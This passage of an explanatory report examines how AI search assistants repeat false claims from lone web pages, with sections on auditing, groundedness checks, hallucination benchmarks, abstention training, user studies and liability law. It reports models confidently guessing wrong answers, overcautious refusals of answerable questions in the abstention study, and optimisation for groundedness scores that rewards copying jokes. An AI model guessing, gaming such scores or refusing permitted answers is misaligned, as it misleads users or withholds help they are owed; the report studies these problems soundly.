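The random sample contains only 20 single-source queries, and there is a 12% chance that none of them fails. The stratified sample contains 2,000, of which about 200 fail, so the auditor can estimate the 10% rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. The auditor can then calculate the overall rate, about one in 1,650, by multiplying each group's failure rate by its share of queries and adding the results.

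Figures for how often people ask each kind of question have to come from query logs, which companies hold. An outside auditor could collect obscure questions and find that 10% of the answers are false, but wouldn't know whether such questions make up 0.5% of use or 5%, a tenfold difference in the number of people affected.

Companies have good reason not to publish their query logs, because the queries can reveal who made them. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Rare queries are especially revealing because they often include the name of a person or a small town. A company could instead sort the queries itself, publish only the size of each group and let an auditor inspect a sample on its premises.

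Auditors should also check the sorting by tracing the origins of some answers that appear to be well supported. If the system counts reposts or several accounts with one owner as separate sources, it will put some single-source queries in the wrong group. In the example, mislabelling just 1% of the largest group in this way would hide single-source queries equal to 0.9% of all use, nearly twice as many as the system had labelled correctly.

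### What groundedness checks miss

A groundedness check passes any answer that copies its source faithfully, including the advice to eat rocks. Checking the attribution as well would help little, because the article itself attributes the advice to "UC Berkeley geologists", and a program that compares sentences would find a match.

A groundedness check can even penalise a correct answer. Suppose an assistant retrieves the rocks article and replies that people shouldn't eat rocks. If no retrieved page states this, a strict check will mark the reply as unsupported, but it would mark advice to eat a rock as fully supported. Training a model mainly to raise its groundedness score could therefore make it more likely to repeat a joke that appears on only one page.

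These checks are still useful against a different failure, when the assistant invents something that isn't on any page. Developers need both kinds of check because each misses errors the other can find.

### Checks that would find a lone bad page

Three additional checks could catch many of the known cases. The first counts the independent origins of each claim rather than the links in the answer. The second flags humorous or user-written pages, based on the whole page and its original publisher. The third searches for evidence against each claim before the assistant repeats it.

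Searching for contrary evidence can work even in a data void if the system changes the question. Few serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat, but doctors have written plenty about the dangers of swallowing things that aren't food. A search for whether eating rocks is safe would probably have found this advice. This is harder for an obscure person's birthday, because there is unlikely to be a page that rules out a false date.

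The table gives a rough judgement of how each check would have done on four earlier cases.

| Case | Counting origins | Flagging humour or user-written text | Searching for contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza | Finds one comment | Flags a forum comment | Finds that glue isn't food |
| Eating rocks | Finds one origin if it matches the repost to The Onion | Works if it identifies the original publisher | Finds medical warnings |
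| Hot dog championship | Finds one page at first, but repetitions complicate the count later | Probably fails on a plainly worded article by a journalist | Finds little until the hoax is exposed |
| The supposed 49ers player | Works if it links his social media accounts | Flags social media posts | Finds team rosters without his name |

No check works in every row, and each would also flag many good answers. In the sampling example, a check that flags every single-source answer would flag a correct one 90% of the time. That is acceptable if the flag only adds a note that the answer rests on one forum post, but it is a serious drawback if the flag makes the assistant refuse to answer.

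Developers could also use the flags to decide which answers people should review. If reviewers can check 1,000 answers a week, a random selection from the example would include about five single-source answers, while one drawn only from the flagged answers would include up to 1,000.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how they behave when they don't know something. Its test comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, which introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

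wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out correct answers, so a model with a rate of 50% may be wrong much less than half the time. In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together these figures give the approximate results per 100 questions:

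| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses more readily than Opus 5.5 when it doesn't know the answer, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. That advantage would shrink on very obscure questions. If a model knew none of the answers and still guessed 57% of the time, it would get 57 out of 100 questions wrong.

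Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. That model still ranked second in Artificial Analysis' overall index, where accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained these weights when it introduced the index's current version. A buyer who looks only at the overall ranking would not see the increase.

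The test is indirect evidence about assistants that search, because it measures knowledge stored in the model and provides no page to copy. A model that outputs "I don't know" in this test might still repeat a joke from a search result.

### Training an assistant to abstain

In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) sorted questions by whether a retrieval-augmented model already knew the answer and whether the retrieved passages contained it. They trained the model to reply "I don't know" only if neither was true.

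Their method also estimates how strongly the model's memory conflicts with what it reads. It calculates three numbers from memory alone, and again after adding the passages. They represent belief that the evidence supports an answer (S), belief that it doesn't (U), and remaining uncertainty. They add up to 1. The conflict score is

κ = S₁U₂ + U₁S₂

where 1 refers to memory and 2 to the estimate with passages. For example, if memory gives S = 0.7 and U = 0.1, and the passages change these to 0.1 and 0.8, the conflict score is 0.57. During training, examples with a high score and little remaining uncertainty count for more.

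The formula is less useful for lone pages on obscure topics. If the model has almost no information about the subject, its first estimate is mostly uncertainty, so S₁ and U₁ are both small and the conflict score is low whatever the page contains. The score can help more with a page recommending glue on pizza, where the model has some information about what is edible, than with a page about an invented sporting event.

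Shin and colleagues tested two models on questions from three public datasets. Their overall score, which balances good answers against good refusals, was 0.604 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.524 for the best rival method. For Qwen3 8B it was 0.545, compared with 0.465. The published rates also imply the following approximate results per 1,000 questions:

| Result | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
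| Correct answers | 378 | 446 |
| Wrong answers | 178 | 392 |
| Refusals when neither memory nor passages had the answer | 225 | 116 |
| Refusals when at least one of them did | 219 | 46 |

After the same training, Llama was more cautious than Qwen. Almost half of Llama's refusals were on questions it should have been able to answer. Qwen rarely refused without good reason, but gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Llama. The single overall score doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to someone choosing a model for medical questions.

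Shin and colleagues didn't test jokes or tell the models who had written a passage. During training, GPT-4o judged whether the passages contained the known correct answer. A live assistant has no known answer to check against, so a lone false page can look just like a lone true one. Shin and colleagues also built a test from recent news events. The paper's main text describes false passages with altered names, but its appendix describes distractors that leave out the answer, so it is unclear how far the test measured resistance to false claims.

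### The cost of silence

Suppose an old dishwasher shows an error code that isn't in its manual, and the manufacturer no longer exists. One forum member took apart the same model and found that the code means a cracked hose. An assistant that refuses to rely on a single user-written page would withhold the only correct answer on the web. The owner might then pay for a repair visit or throw the machine away.

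We can quantify this with the abstention rule from earlier. If 90% of single-source answers are right, refusing all of them loses nine correct answers for every false one it prevents. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may well be true of advice about mixing medicines, but it is unlikely to be true of advice about a dishwasher hose.

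A refusal to answer can also harm the people the answer would have been about. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, argues that legal liability will make answer engines too cautious to name businesses about which the available information is ambiguous. This is a prediction in a trade publication, not a measured effect, but it is plausible because a new shop with one review has the same kind of evidence behind it as the invented restaurant Sol Azteca.

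For the dishwasher, the assistant could say that the diagnosis comes from a single unconfirmed forum post, since the owner can check a hose at little risk. That warning wouldn't be enough for a dose of medicine, because a reader might follow the advice anyway.

### Whether users check

Few people open the links in an AI summary. Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked one of the summary's links in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. They clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

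Google objected that the study's queries weren't representative. The comparison also doesn't prove that the summaries reduced clicks, because the questions that get summaries differ in kind from those that don't. But the 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, and it suggests that a citation alone rarely leads anyone to discover that a page is a joke.

Expressing doubt in the answer itself may work better. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect. The study tested doubts about the answer, so a warning about a weak source might not work as well.

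Ratings next to links have worked less well. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) got people to install a browser extension that displayed NewsGuard's ratings of news sites. On average, the extension didn't measurably improve the quality of the news they read or reduce their false beliefs, though the heaviest readers of unreliable sites switched to somewhat better ones.

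Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carried a warning, people judged the unmarked false headlines to be more accurate than they otherwise would. If an assistant warns users when an answer relies on a single source, but mistakes three accounts with one owner for three sources, the missing warning could make a false answer more convincing.

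Users can partly protect themselves by asking an assistant where a claim first appeared and whether an independent source has confirmed it. As the 49ers case shows, this helps only if it leads to a source with a different origin.

### EU rules on search services and AI models

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives regulators some access to the information that outside auditors lack. Search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks" every year, including risks to public health and elections, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission put Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in this group in 2023, and in March 2024 it asked both how they were handling risks from generative AI, including false information.

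The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study those risks, under rules that took effect in October 2025. Researchers could use this data to find the size of each group for a stratified sample. However, a company can ask the authorities to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers would also have to show that individual bad pages contribute to a systemic risk, which is easier for health questions than for cooking questions.

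Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models to also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's explicit accuracy requirement covers only "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, so it doesn't apply to answering everyday web searches.

Neither law sets a maximum error rate for AI answers, requires an assistant to abstain when evidence is thin, or makes a company report how many answers depend on one source. A regulator that wanted such reports could start with three figures for each type of question: the share of answers that depend on a single independent source, the error rate in a checked sample of those answers, and the time the company takes to correct an answer after a complaint.

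### The Munich injunction

Courts have gone further than these laws, but only in disputes about reputation. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich prohibited Google from repeating an AI Overview's false claims about two publishing companies. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes this as the first German ruling that Google is directly responsible for defamatory content in AI Overviews. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) lists the claims, including that one company lured customers into subscription traps, demanded payment from people who had already paid and often changed its name.

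The court gave three reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The overviews use Google's own words, they contained claims that weren't in any source, and people harmed by machine-generated falsehoods would have no remedy if the law treated overviews like search results. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Google disagrees with the ruling, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). It argued in court that users were responsible for checking the results, but the judges rejected this. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google later said it designs overviews to "reflect" information already on the web.

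That defence is weak when the claims weren't on the web, but stronger when the system faithfully copied a joke. The court's second reason wouldn't apply to a copied joke, and its third would be less persuasive because the victim could sue the original author, though they may never find that author if it is a pseudonymous forum user. A preliminary injunction from a regional court doesn't settle whether Google's rewording would be enough to make it liable. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno regards the falsehood in the Munich case as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual.

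Defamation law also depends on a victim noticing the problem. The publishers' lawyers had written to Google in February, before the April hearing. An assistant that recommends eating rocks doesn't damage anyone's reputation, so nobody could bring a similar claim.

### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to sexual assault and a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge called such cases "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents in letting this one proceed. The decision doesn't establish that Google is liable, and it concerns a chatbot rather than a search summary.

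In a closer case, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 over a claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says the claim was false.

In other lawsuits over AI Overviews, the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media complained about the feature's use of their content and its effect on their business, not about its accuracy. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, reports that a federal judge sided with Google against both companies. Those rulings don't show whether a user could sue over a false answer.

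US consumer-protection law bans deceptive business practices, so a regulator could act against a company that exaggerated how reliable its assistant was. Regulators do not seem to have taken such action over an assistant that repeated a joke or a single false web page.

### Changes to European liability law

A new EU product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the developer was negligent. But under its introductory text, information is not a product. Someone who fell ill after following an assistant's advice would have to argue that the defect was in the software and not just in the information it displayed, and courts have not yet decided how to distinguish the two.

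In 2022 the Commission also proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. It dropped the proposal in 2025, so claimants still depend on each country's law for harm outside the product rules.
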